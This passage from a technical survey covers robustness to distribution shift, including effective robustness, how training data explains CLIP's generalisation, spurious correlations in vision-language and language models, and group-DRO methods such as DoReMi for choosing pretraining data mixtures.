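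The method searches for a negative correlation, so some of what it finds could have other causes. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so general difficulty does not explain the negative correlation. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that this also rules out label noise, but the check may not be sufficient. A better model is more likely to disagree with a wrong label, so mislabelled images can produce a negative correlation by themselves. Even if they are a small part of a subset, they could make its correlation negative if the models do about equally well on the rest.

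The study compares networks and hyperparameters rather than training objectives, so it does not show that invariant learning helps. It does identify subsets where a benefit could have gone unnoticed. To demonstrate a benefit, IRM or group DRO would have to beat a well-tuned ERM on these subsets, with hyperparameters chosen without using them.

Model selection would be harder on the subsets than on the full benchmarks, because higher accuracy in the subsets' training domains goes with lower accuracy at test time. Training-domain selection therefore tends to choose the wrong model, as it does on Colored MNIST. The separate validation domains in *WILDS* would help only if the spurious relation changed in the same direction in them as in the test domain, and if the developer looked beyond average accuracy on them.

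## Whether broad pretraining data teaches models to generalise

The better pretrained weights in ERM++ could have helped because their features carry over to new domains, or because the pretraining data included examples from those domains. Benchmark scores do not distinguish between these explanations, so researchers have retrained models after removing particular kinds of images from the training data.

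### Reading an effective robustness plot

Because accuracy on the line is so common, a high score under shift may only reflect a better model overall. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore introduced effective robustness, the accuracy under shift beyond what accuracy on the original test set predicts. Researchers plot many ordinary models, with accuracy on ImageNet's own test set on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the shifted test set on the vertical axis, and fit a curve $\beta$ through the points. The effective robustness of a new model $f$ is its height above the curve:

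$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{shift}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{original}}(f)\big)$$

For example, suppose a model is 68.3% accurate on ImageNet and 44.8% accurate on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains black-and-white sketches of the same kinds of object. Models trained only on ImageNet that score 68.3% there get about 14% on the sketches. The first model's effective robustness is the difference between the two sketch scores, about 31 points.

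A model can also gain effective robustness by getting worse. Suppose a model scores 70% on ImageNet and 50% under shift, as the curve predicts. Replacing half of its answers with random guesses lowers these scores to about 35% and 25%. If the curve predicts 19% under shift for a model that scores 35% on ImageNet, effective robustness has risen from zero to 6 points, although the model is now worse on both test sets. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* therefore also reports relative robustness, the change in accuracy under shift that a method causes. A useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness. Few of the 204 models in the paper's comparison did, and none improved both by a large amount.

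### What makes CLIP robust

CLIP changed expectations about generalisation in 2021. It consists of an image network and a text network, which OpenAI trained together on 400 million captioned images from the web. The training loss is contrastive, meaning that it is lower when an image and its own caption have similar features and mismatched images and captions have dissimilar ones. To classify an image without further training (zero-shot), the model compares the image's features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest match.

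*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that its zero-shot models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under distribution shift by up to 75%. The paper suggests this is to be expected because a model that never trained on ImageNet cannot have learned patterns that hold only there.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, examined five possible causes of CLIP's robustness.

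| Possible cause | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of training data | Earlier studies that trained on random subsets of a dataset | Accuracy changed, effective robustness did not |
| Captions during training | A CLIP model and an ordinary classifier trained on the same ImageNet images | Both followed roughly the same curve |
| Text prompts at test time | More than 100 experiments with different prompts | Effective robustness rose only as accuracy fell, as with random guesses |
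| Contrastive loss | Several contrastive methods trained on ImageNet without text | Little or no effective robustness |
| Source of the images | A classifier trained on varied Flickr photographs with very little use of text | Effective robustness similar to CLIP's on the same images |

Testing the effect of captions required images with both class labels and natural text. Many ImageNet photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so researchers recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. Starting training from OpenAI's pretrained text network raised accuracy but did not increase effective robustness.

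The last test used about 15 million Flickr images. A network first trained on the images alone, then learned ImageNet's classes from only the 1.7 million images whose title or description mentioned exactly one class. It was 35.7% accurate on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under distribution shift. CLIP, trained on the same images with all their captions, scored 37.9% and 19.9%.

Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution accounts for nearly all of CLIP's robustness. Captions help indirectly, because they let developers train on a wide variety of images without labelling them. But the experiments do not show which property of the distribution matters. Varied photographs might teach a network to recognise objects in any style, or the web data might simply contain many sketches.

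### Removing images that resemble the test set

ImageNet-Sketch is a new domain for models trained on ImageNet, but models trained on web data may already have seen similar sketches. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, compared ImageNet-Sketch with LAION-400M, a public web dataset of about 400 million captioned images. They found that LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the sketches, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 69% of the sketches with near-duplicates in its training data, but only 35% of those with no similar counterpart.

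To measure how much such matches contribute, the researchers made LAION as dissimilar to the test images as ImageNet is:

1. For each test image, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, using the features of a CLIP model.
2. Remove every LAION image that is more similar to the test image than that.
3. Train a new CLIP model from scratch on what remains.

The base dataset combined LAION-200M, from which duplicates had already been removed, with ImageNet's training images. ImageNet-R, in the last column, contains paintings, cartoons and other artistic depictions.

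| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M and ImageNet | None | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Without images close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Without images close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Accuracy on the sketches fell by only 5.4 points when the researchers removed the most similar images from the training set. The resulting model, used in the worked example above, has an effective robustness of about 31 points, compared with about 36 before the removal. Copies and close matches of the test images therefore explain a small part of CLIP's advantage. Mayilvahanan and colleagues attributed the rest to the scale and diversity of the data, but noted that sketches of other animals and objects had stayed in the training set.

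### Removing a whole domain

In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the entire domain from the training data to find out how much of CLIP's performance came from domain contamination. Domain contamination occurs when training data includes examples from a domain that is supposed to be unseen, even if it contains no copies of test images.

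This required sorting LAION-200M by style. The researchers labelled 19,000 of its images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. An image counted as natural if it preserved fine texture, as photographs do, and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, as in most sketches, paintings and graphics. Images with elements of both, such as a photograph of a hand drawing an aeroplane, were ambiguous.

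They trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images and kept the rest for validation and testing. They then set each classifier's confidence threshold so that 98% of the validation images it accepted belonged to the domain. At these strict thresholds, the classifiers found only 41% of the natural images and 35% of the renditions in the validation set. Because LAION-200M is so large, they still yielded 57 million natural images (LAION-Natural) and 16 million renditions (LAION-Rendition). Nearly two thirds of the images were in neither set.

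The test sets needed cleaning too. The researchers labelled a sample of 1,000 ImageNet-R images and classed 22 as natural and 119 as ambiguous. Of 1,000 "real" photographs from DomainNet, 111 were renditions. The researchers applied the same classifiers to the test sets and kept only clear cases, which reduced ImageNet-R from 30,000 images to 15,847.

They then trained CLIP models from scratch on different datasets of 57 million images. The table shows average accuracy over five test sets of photographs and seven of renditions.

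| Training data | Photographs, cleaned tests | Renditions, cleaned tests | Renditions, original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% | 22.0% |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% | 40.5% |
| 16 million replaced with renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% | 41.5% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% | 40.7% |

Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point. The number of training images stayed the same, so the difference comes from their content. The two sets of images may also differ in which objects they show, and the experiment did not control for this.

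The researchers repeated the comparison between models trained on LAION-Natural and models trained on random samples of LAION-200M, using 4 million to 57 million images. On most rendition test sets, the model trained on natural images was about 40% as accurate as the other model at every dataset size. The researchers expect the same result with larger datasets, but nobody has yet run that experiment without domain contamination.

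Even so, 17.8% is far above chance on test sets with hundreds of classes, so a model does learn something about renditions from photographs. A few per cent of LAION-Natural may not be clear photographs, which could account for some of this accuracy. But models trained on more natural images also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them, which is further evidence that some features transfer from photographs to renditions.

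On other shifts, where the test images were photographs with unusual viewpoints, backgrounds or subjects, models trained on LAION-Natural had about the same effective robustness as models trained on all of LAION. They may have generalised from varied photographs, but web photographs also include many unusual viewpoints and backgrounds, so the training data may have contained similar images.

### The best mixture of photographs and renditions

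A developer who needs a model to work on both natural images and renditions has to decide how much of each to include in the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues varied the proportions while keeping the total number of images fixed, and looked for the best overall accuracy across the two domains. The paper's main text puts the best ratio of renditions to natural images between 1:3 and 1:1, but a figure caption puts it between 1:1 and 3:1, so the two ranges overlap only at equal amounts.

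The results for 57 million images do not distinguish between them. Increasing the number of renditions from 13 million to 16 million raised accuracy on renditions by 1.3 points and lowered accuracy on photographs by 0.4, so the average was still rising at about one rendition to 2.6 photographs. LAION-Rendition has too few images to test equal amounts at this size. The best ratio also depends on how much each domain matters in deployment, since a developer who expects only photographs gains little from adding renditions.

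### Why both experiments can be right

The two experiments removed different images from the training data. For a test image that is a sketch of a dog, the 2023 procedure removed images that resembled it more closely than anything in ImageNet did, which would mostly be other sketches of dogs. Sketches of cats and horses stayed in the data, and so did photographs of dogs, so a model could still learn what sketches look like and what dogs look like, and combine the two. The 2024 experiment also removed the sketches of cats and horses.

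Mayilvahanan and colleagues confirmed this by running their classifiers on the pruned datasets from 2023, which still contained between 11 and 13 million of the roughly 16 million clear renditions. So CLIP needs examples of the test images' style, but not near-copies of the images. If a model recognises a sketched dog after seeing only sketches of other things, it is still generalising to a new combination of object and style, but not to a new domain.

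The curve used to measure effective robustness comes from models trained on ImageNet, where only about 0.4% of the images are clear renditions. In LAION-200M, at least 7.9% are, so a CLIP model's height above the curve on ImageNet-Sketch reflects both how well it generalises and how many sketches it has seen. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) also suggests that data overlap explains at least part of CLIP's robustness to natural shifts. It found that CLIP was not robust to artificially altered images or adversarial attacks.

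### What pretraining cannot undo

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained model on data for their own task, and that data may contain spurious correlations. Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose a rule of thumb: pretraining helps a model extrapolate beyond the fine-tuning data but does not correct biases within it. It can therefore help with out-of-support shifts, such as from day to night, but not with in-support shifts, such as a change in how many cats are indoors.

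They prove a version of this for logistic regression. Suppose the fine-tuning inputs all lie in a subspace $W$ of the possible inputs, and the loss has a minimum. With a suitable step size, gradient descent from starting weights $w_{\mathrm{init}}$ reaches

$$\hat w=w^*+\mathrm{proj}_{W^\perp}w_{\mathrm{init}}$$

where $w^*$ depends only on the fine-tuning data, and the second term is the part of the starting weights perpendicular to $W$. As in Zhai and colleagues' argument about reweighting, gradient steps cannot change the weights in any direction that the training inputs lack.

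For example, suppose a classifier distinguishes cats from dogs using three input features: the animal's shape, whether it is indoors, and how dark the photograph is. If every fine-tuning photograph has a darkness of zero, the weight on darkness never changes. Pretraining may have set that weight to a sensible value, whereas a random initial value could ruin predictions at night. But the fine-tuning data determines the weight on being indoors, regardless of what the model learned in pretraining.

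The theorem covers a linear model trained to convergence, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the rule on neural networks. They altered ImageNet to create two shifts of each kind. One in-support shift changed the class proportions, and the other broke a correlation between an image's tint and its class. One out-of-support shift added tints absent from training, and the other turned the images upside down. Pretrained models had substantial effective robustness to the out-of-support shifts and almost none to the in-support ones.

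They also compared 55 pretrained models, fine-tuned on ImageNet, with 78 models trained on ImageNet from scratch. Some of the pretrained models had high effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch. On ImageNet-V2, a test set that closely resembles the original, no model's effective robustness exceeded 1.8 points, although the largest model had a billion parameters and had learned from two billion captioned images. The researchers then separated the sketches that could plausibly have come from ImageNet from those that could not, and found that pretraining helped much more with the second group.

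"Extrapolation" here means going beyond the fine-tuning data. The pretraining data may well have included sketches, in which case domain contamination explains part of the gain on ImageNet-Sketch. Upside-down photographs are presumably much rarer on the web, so the gain on those is better evidence that pretraining can help with inputs new to the model.

Pretraining and methods against dataset bias address different failures, so a developer can combine them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did this on the satellite-image task from *WILDS*, where the model has to handle images from later years and do well in every region. Pretraining and last-layer retraining each gave some effective robustness, and together they gave more. The two methods mostly corrected errors on different images, and the combination corrected most of the errors that either method corrected alone.

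### Fine-tuning on 64 images

The rule suggests that a fine-tuning set can be small and narrow as long as it is unbiased, because pretraining can supply the variety. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on hair colour in CelebA, where 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. They took 32 photographs, deliberately all of women, and used an image editor to change blond hair to non-blond and vice versa, leaving everything else the same. Age, hairstyle and background are therefore uncorrelated with hair colour across the 64 images.

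A CLIP model fine-tuned on these 64 images had high accuracy and high effective robustness, measured by worst-group accuracy. The same model fine-tuned on all of CelebA had very little effective robustness. Models trained from scratch on the edited photographs were also robust, but they needed many more of these photographs to approach the pretrained model's accuracy. They also did worse on men, whom the edited set did not include.

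Editing images worked better than choosing an equal number of images from each group, probably because an edited pair differs only in hair colour. But the developer has to know which feature should decide the label and be able to change only that feature. This is straightforward for hair colour but much harder for a tumour on a tissue slide.

### Spurious correlations in vision-language models

Cohen-Wang and colleagues studied bias in fine-tuning data. Broad pretraining data has biases too, and more recent studies suggest that large models learn them. The questions in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* cover 124 spurious correlations, such as the one between umbrellas and rain. A model shown a person with an umbrella in bright sunshine may answer that it is raining. All 15 models tested scored below the 40.7% expected from random guessing.

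The researchers built this deliberately hard test from 11,225 questions in existing benchmarks that GPT-4o had got wrong. GPT-4o flagged 1,717 of these errors as possibly due to spurious correlations, and human annotators agreed in 194 cases. For each of these, the researchers generated ten images with the suspected feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases where the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

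This comparison is good evidence that the feature itself causes errors. Such errors seem to be a minority, since the confirmed cases make up about 1% of GPT-4o's mistakes, though the strict selection probably missed others. The 15 models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks.

Fine-tuning on generated images with misleading features also improved accuracy on spurious correlations that were not in the fine-tuning data. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, this accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. One possible explanation is that the obvious answer was wrong in every fine-tuning example, so the model learned to avoid obvious answers in general. Adding ordinary questions to the fine-tuning data reduced both the gain and the loss, giving 64.8% on the unseen spurious correlations and 74.5% on ordinary questions.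 All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### Sentence patterns in language models

A sentence's grammatical pattern can become a spurious feature. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". The second question is meaningless, but it has the same sequence of parts of speech as the first.

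Researchers used 21,606 factual prompts to fine-tune OLMo-2, a family of open language models pretrained on about 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each type of fact, such as a city's country or a book's genre, had its own sentence pattern. At test time, the researchers either kept the usual pattern or used another type's pattern.

| Model size | Usual pattern | Usual pattern, key words replaced by antonyms | Pattern of another type of fact |
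|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 93% | 90% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 90% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 93% | 40% |

The models gave the same answer even when antonyms reversed the meaning of the prompt, but they often failed when the pattern changed, and larger models did no better.

The drop in the last column probably overstates the problem. The researchers used neutral phrases such as "shares an established relationship with" so that no word would reveal the type of fact. When a person has a birthplace, an occupation and a native language, the pattern may be the only sign of which one to name, so a model can reasonably use it. The high accuracy with antonyms is clearer evidence that the models made little use of meaning.

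This experiment also shows a limit of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' rule. Each type of fact occurred with only one pattern in fine-tuning, so a fact with another type's pattern is a new combination, and pretraining might have been expected to help. OLMo-2's pretraining data included a great deal of text in which the same facts appear in many different sentences, but the model still relied on the pattern after fine-tuning.

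Shaib and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in models they had not fine-tuned. When asked whether messages were positive or negative, GPT-4o had an accuracy on reworded prompts of 69% with familiar patterns and 36% with unfamiliar ones. However, they counted a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly with the original wording, so higher accuracy on slight rewordings of those prompts would be expected whatever the cause. They call the GPT-4o results speculative because they could not confirm that the model had been trained on the data in question. They did not test reasoning models.

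### How developers curate pretraining data

If a model's robustness depends largely on what its training data contains, choosing that data is a way to prepare for distribution shift. Curation mostly means removing duplicates, filtering out poor examples and deciding how much to take from each source.

Removing duplicates within the training data mainly saves computation. Halving LAION-400M in this way lowered CLIP's accuracy from 62.9% to 62.1% on ImageNet and from 49.4% to 48.6% on ImageNet-Sketch. Removing near-duplicates of test images, by contrast, is meant to prevent inflated test scores.

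Filtering is harder to study because developers usually change the model and the training procedure along with the data. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) fixes everything except the data. Participants choose a training set from a pool of up to 12.8 billion captioned web images. Standard code then trains a CLIP model on it and tests the model on 38 tasks. Every model in a size class processes the same number of examples, so training makes more passes over a smaller set.

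The researchers built the pool from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They downloaded 16.8 billion captioned images, then removed about 19% as unsafe, along with near-duplicates of the test images. They then compared simple filters, some of which used an existing CLIP model to score how well each caption matched its image.

| Filter, largest size class | Pairs kept | ImageNet | Average over six shifted versions of ImageNet | Average over all 38 tasks |
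|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 61.2% | 62.1% |
| English captions that match the image (LAION's rule) | 1.3 billion | 75.5% | 63.7% | 63.6% |
| Best-matching 30% of captions | 3.8 billion | 76.4% | 65.5% | 65.0% |
| Best-matching 30%, and image resembles ImageNet's | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 67.9% | 66.3% |

The best filter discarded almost 90% of the pool and raised ImageNet accuracy by 6.9 points with the same amount of computation. Random subsets never beat the full pool, so the benefit came from which examples the filter kept. Average accuracy on the shifted test sets rose by 6.7 points but stayed about 11 points below ImageNet accuracy, so filtering did not make the model noticeably more robust relative to its ImageNet accuracy.

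A filter can also remove domains that the model will need. With a pool of 1.28 billion image-caption pairs, Gadre and colleagues compared keeping images that look like ImageNet's with keeping images whose captions mention ImageNet's classes. The image filter gained 11.3 points on ImageNet and 7.6 on the shifted test sets, while the caption filter gained 10.2 and 8.7. A likely reason is that a sketch of a dog has "dog" in its caption but does not look like ImageNet's photographs, so only the caption filter keeps it.

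Every filter therefore relies on an assumption about deployment. In an extreme case, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) selected 100 million LAION images for their similarity to six ImageNet test sets. A CLIP model trained on these images roughly matched one trained on twice as many, but a developer preparing for an unseen domain could not select data this way because they would not have the test images.

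*DataComp* also lets participants add other sources. In one experiment with the 1.28-billion pool, adding four existing image collections to the filtered web data raised ImageNet accuracy by 4.3 points. Language model developers face the same choices with text. They have to set the proportions of many sources and may also filter out documents for safety.

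## Worst-case weighting of data in language models

Developers can use group DRO to set the proportions of pretraining sources, such as web pages, code or court opinions, without knowing what people will use the model for. Each source counts as a group, and the aim is to avoid a high loss on any of them.

Oren and colleagues applied this idea to language models in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019). The worst-case weighting of individual sentences could put all its weight on invalid ones, so they reweighted topics instead. Their uncertainty set contains every topic mixture $p$ that satisfies $\alpha\,p(z)\le p^{\mathrm{train}}(z)$ for each topic $z$, so with $\alpha=0.2$ no topic's share can exceed five times its share of the training data.

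*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) used group DRO to choose a data mixture rather than to produce a robust model, and then trained a different model on that mixture in the ordinary way.

### Three training runs

DoReMi trains three models in turn:

1. A small reference model learns from an initial mixture, such as the dataset's default proportions, with ERM.
2. A second small model, the proxy, trains with group DRO. The weight of each source rises with its excess loss, which is the proxy's loss minus the reference model's loss on the same text.
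3. The large model trains with ERM on data sampled according to the proxy's source weights, averaged over all the steps of the second run.

If $L_i$ is the average loss per token on source $i$, the second run solves

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\alpha}\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\big[L_i(\theta)-L_i^{\mathrm{ref}}\big]$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ are non-negative and sum to one. The group DRO update needs non-negative losses, so the algorithm counts the excess as zero for any token that the proxy predicts at least as well as the reference model. It also mixes 0.1% of equal weighting into every update, which stops any source from disappearing.

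### Why excess loss instead of raw loss

Suppose one source consists of serial numbers and another of recipes. Serial numbers are mostly random, so no model can predict them well. Partway through the second run, the losses might be as follows.

| Source | Proxy's loss | Reference model's loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers | 4.1 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| Recipes | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

With equal starting weights and a step size of 1, one update based on raw loss gives serial numbers 83% of the weight. Further updates would raise this share, although the model would learn almost nothing from more serial numbers. An update based on excess loss instead gives recipes 62% of the weight. Very easy text, such as the same software licence repeated thousands of times, also gets little weight, because the proxy's loss on it soon matches the reference model's.

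Xie and colleagues tested the alternatives with 280-million-parameter models. The average loss per token over all sources was 2.32 with the default mixture and 2.13 with DoReMi. Using the proxy's raw loss raised it to 2.62, and favouring the sources that were easiest for the reference model raised it to 4.18. The loss on the worst source was also higher with raw loss (2.66) than with the default mixture (2.39).

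The reference loss that DoReMi subtracts to get excess loss resembles the baselines that Słowik and Bottou recommend, except that it comes from one small model trained on all the sources instead of a separate model for each group. If that model learned a source badly, perhaps because the initial mixture contained little of it, the source can have a low excess loss even though a model could still learn much from it.

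### Results with an 8-billion-parameter model

In their main experiment, Xie and colleagues used the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources. They used two 280-million-parameter models to set the weight of each source in the training data for an 8-billion-parameter model. They then tested the large model on five tasks, mostly factual question answering, with one worked example in each prompt. Its average accuracy was 26.6%, against 20.0% for the same model trained on the default mixture. It reached the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models took 8% of the computation needed to train the large one in full, so reaching that accuracy took a little under half the usual computation. These results are from 2023, and both large models are weak by current standards.

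The new mixture raised the share of Pile-CC, a broad sample of web pages, from the default 11% to 61%, and cut the share of scientific papers from ArXiv from 10.5% to 0.4%. Yet the large model's loss fell on all 22 sources, including those that had lost most of their share.

Xie and colleagues explain how this could happen with a toy problem. Three sources each use three tokens, and a simple model estimates each token's probability, starting from the guess that all three are equally likely. After $n$ samples from a source, the expected squared error is

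$$\frac{nH+\Delta}{(n+1)^2}$$

where $H$ measures how random the source is and $\Delta$ how far the initial guess is from the truth. With 30 samples to distribute, equal shares are worse for every source than the mixture on the right.

| Token probabilities | Samples, equal shares | Error | Samples, new mixture | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 10 | 0.006 | 12 | 0.004 |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 10 | 0.040 | 18 | 0.024 |
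| 33%, 33%, 33% | 10 | 0.055 | 0 | 0 |

The third source needs no data because the initial guess happens to be right. Real sources don't fit this example as well, since a physics paper is hard to predict but far from random. The explanation also relies on some sources being much easier or harder than others, which the measured losses don't clearly support. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the default mixture had a loss between 1.58 and 1.71 on every source. A simpler possibility is that varied web pages contain much of what the model needs to predict the other sources.

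### Later ways of choosing a mixture

Many later methods train small models on different mixtures, fit a function that predicts the loss from the proportions, and pick the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, return to adjusting the weights during training. They report that DoReMi's weights vary widely from step to step because each update depends on the losses in one small batch.

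The ByDoRe method learns a probability distribution over mixtures. A small network takes the current loss on each source and outputs the parameters of this distribution. The algorithm draws a mixture, trains the proxy on it, and adjusts the network so that the proxy's loss on a validation set falls. A penalty helps keep the distribution close to uniform. The final mixture is the distribution's average. ByDoRe therefore optimises performance on text that the developer chooses and does not optimise for the worst case over sources.

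Yuan and colleagues compared the methods on 17 of the Pile's sources. For each mixture they trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens and tested it on 13 tasks. The RegMix, AutoScale and MDE methods fit a function.

| Mixture | Average accuracy | Computation to find it (10¹⁶ operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 45.75% | – |
| Pile-CC only | 47.83% | – |
| MDE | 45.47% | 10 |
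| AutoScale | 46.15% | 26 |
| DoReMi | 47.94% | 210 |
| RegMix | 48.22% | 307 |
| ByDoRe | 48.50% | 2.4 |

ByDoRe had the highest average, but it led DoReMi by only about half a point. Training on Pile-CC alone came within 0.7 points of the best mixture, so using only web pages gave most of the improvement over the hand-set proportions. ByDoRe's search also used far less compute than DoReMi's. The difference matters little here, because training the large model takes roughly 90,000 of the table's units, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, and even DoReMi's search adds only about 0.2% to that.

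*DataFlex* (2026) compares DoReMi with online data mixing (ODM), which changes the proportions while the main model trains. With 6 billion tokens of SlimPajama, another public text collection, DoReMi had the lowest overall loss. It did best on the two largest sources, while ODM did best on small ones such as books and ArXiv. In this experiment, a worst-case objective helped common data most, unlike on Waterbirds, where group DRO helps the rare groups. With 30 billion tokens, ODM had the lowest overall loss and was better on six of the seven sources. Both methods beat a fixed mixture on the MMLU knowledge test, but the best score was 26%, one point above the 25% expected from guessing.

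### Whether the weights transfer

For DoReMi to work, the data weights learned with a small proxy model must also suit a much larger model. Xie and colleagues varied the size of the proxy and kept the large model at 8 billion parameters.

| Proxy size | Accuracy of the large model | Share of Pile-CC | Share of OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No proxy (default mixture) | 20.0% | 11% | 12% |
| 70 million | 21.1% | – | – |
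| 150 million | 22.5% | – | – |
| 280 million | 26.6% | 61% | 10% |
| 1 billion | 22.3% | 12% | 33% |

The gain of 6.5 points came from using the best of the four proxy sizes, and the others gave gains of between 1 and 2.5 points. The largest proxy favoured a different collection of web pages. It also had a higher loss than an ordinary model of the same size on all 22 sources. Xie and colleagues suspect that it performed poorly because group DRO multiplies losses by its weights instead of sampling more data from the sources with high weights. ByDoRe's experiments are consistent with this explanation, since sampling by weight lowered validation loss faster than multiplying losses did.

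Evidence from other methods is mixed. In *Olmix* (2026), proxies with at least 15 million parameters ranked mixtures in nearly the same order as 1-billion-parameter models, with a rank correlation of about 0.89. For 1-million-parameter proxies, the correlation was 0.73, which the paper describes as unreliable. *MergeMix* (2026) reports that a mixture chosen with an 8-billion-parameter model beat a hand-tuned mixture when used to train a 16-billion-parameter model. The second model was only twice as large as the first, whereas DoReMi's main experiment scaled up by a factor of about 30.

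The best mixture can also change systematically with scale. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) found that larger models do best with more knowledge-rich text and less mathematics and code. The amount of training matters too. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the loss on Enron emails was lower than on GitHub code until about 0.95 billion tokens, and higher afterwards. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) models such changes explicitly by fitting formulas to small runs and extrapolating them. The resulting weights beat equal weights for a vision model with 1 billion parameters.

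DoReMi's weights apply to particular sources, so they do not carry over directly from one corpus to another. The procedure can be rerun on a new corpus, but the benefit varies. On the dataset used to train Google's GLaM model, one round of DoReMi did about as well as equal weights. A second round, which used the first round's weights as the initial mixture, matched weights that developers had tuned on the test tasks. Xie and colleagues suggest that the benefit was smaller than on the Pile because the GLaM dataset has fewer sources to reweight.

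### Problems grouped by difficulty

Developers also apply group DRO after pretraining. Reinforcement learning for reasoning trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each problem and scores each answer's reward $r_j$ relative to the others:

$$A_j=\frac{r_j-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. If one of four answers is correct, that answer scores 1.73 and the others −0.58, so training makes the correct answer more likely. If all four are correct or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The "group" in GRPO is this set of answers to one problem, whereas a group in DRO is a set of problems.

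Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, form the DRO groups from the model's own results. They track how often at least one of eight answers to a problem is correct and sort the problems into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. A problem moves to another bin as the model improves. They tested two methods separately:

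- Prompt-GDRO gives more weight to problems in bins with a high average training loss.
- Rollout-GDRO changes how many answers the model generates for each problem, keeping the average at four.

The second method relies on the fact that, if the training signal in bin $b$ has variance $v_b$, the overall noise is lowest when the number of answers in each bin is proportional to $\sqrt{v_b}$. For example, if two equally common bins have variances of 1 and 9 and there are eight answers to divide between them, the best split is two for the first bin and six for the second. This gives an average noise of 1.0, compared with 1.25 for an even split.

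The researchers trained three Qwen3 base models on about 14,000 mathematics problems. The table shows how often at least one of eight answers was correct, averaged over the test sets.

| Model size | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

The gains are between 5 and 7 points, but each figure comes from the run's best checkpoint, so they are all probably somewhat optimistic. They are also averages, although the objective concerns the worst group. Panaganti and colleagues measured the worst group only in a small separate study of Prompt-GDRO on the MATH benchmark, where accuracy rose from 33.9% to 39.6%.

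In practice, Prompt-GDRO shifted weight towards bins with success rates of 60–90%, rather than simply towards the problems that the model fails most often. A high loss is different from a high failure rate because the scores for each problem add up to zero, which keeps the part of the loss that depends on rewards close to zero until the model has changed since generating the answers. Favouring these bins may be useful, since a problem the model never solves provides no signal, but it is closer to choosing problems of a suitable difficulty than to protecting the worst group.

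### Following the worst source during training

The source with the highest loss can change as a model learns. Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, saw it change 20 to 41 times per thousand steps on average, depending on the type of training. They measure an algorithm by

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_k L_k(\theta_t)-T\min_\theta\max_k L_k(\theta)$$

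which is the worst source's loss added up over all $T$ steps, minus what it would have been with the best possible fixed model. They call this dynamic regret. It compares losses over a training run, whereas regret for an agent compares its return in one situation with the best achievable there.

Their algorithm, DUCB-OGD, sees only the loss of the source it has just sampled. At each step it picks the source with the highest value of

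$$\hat L_k+\frac{c}{\sqrt{N_k}}$$

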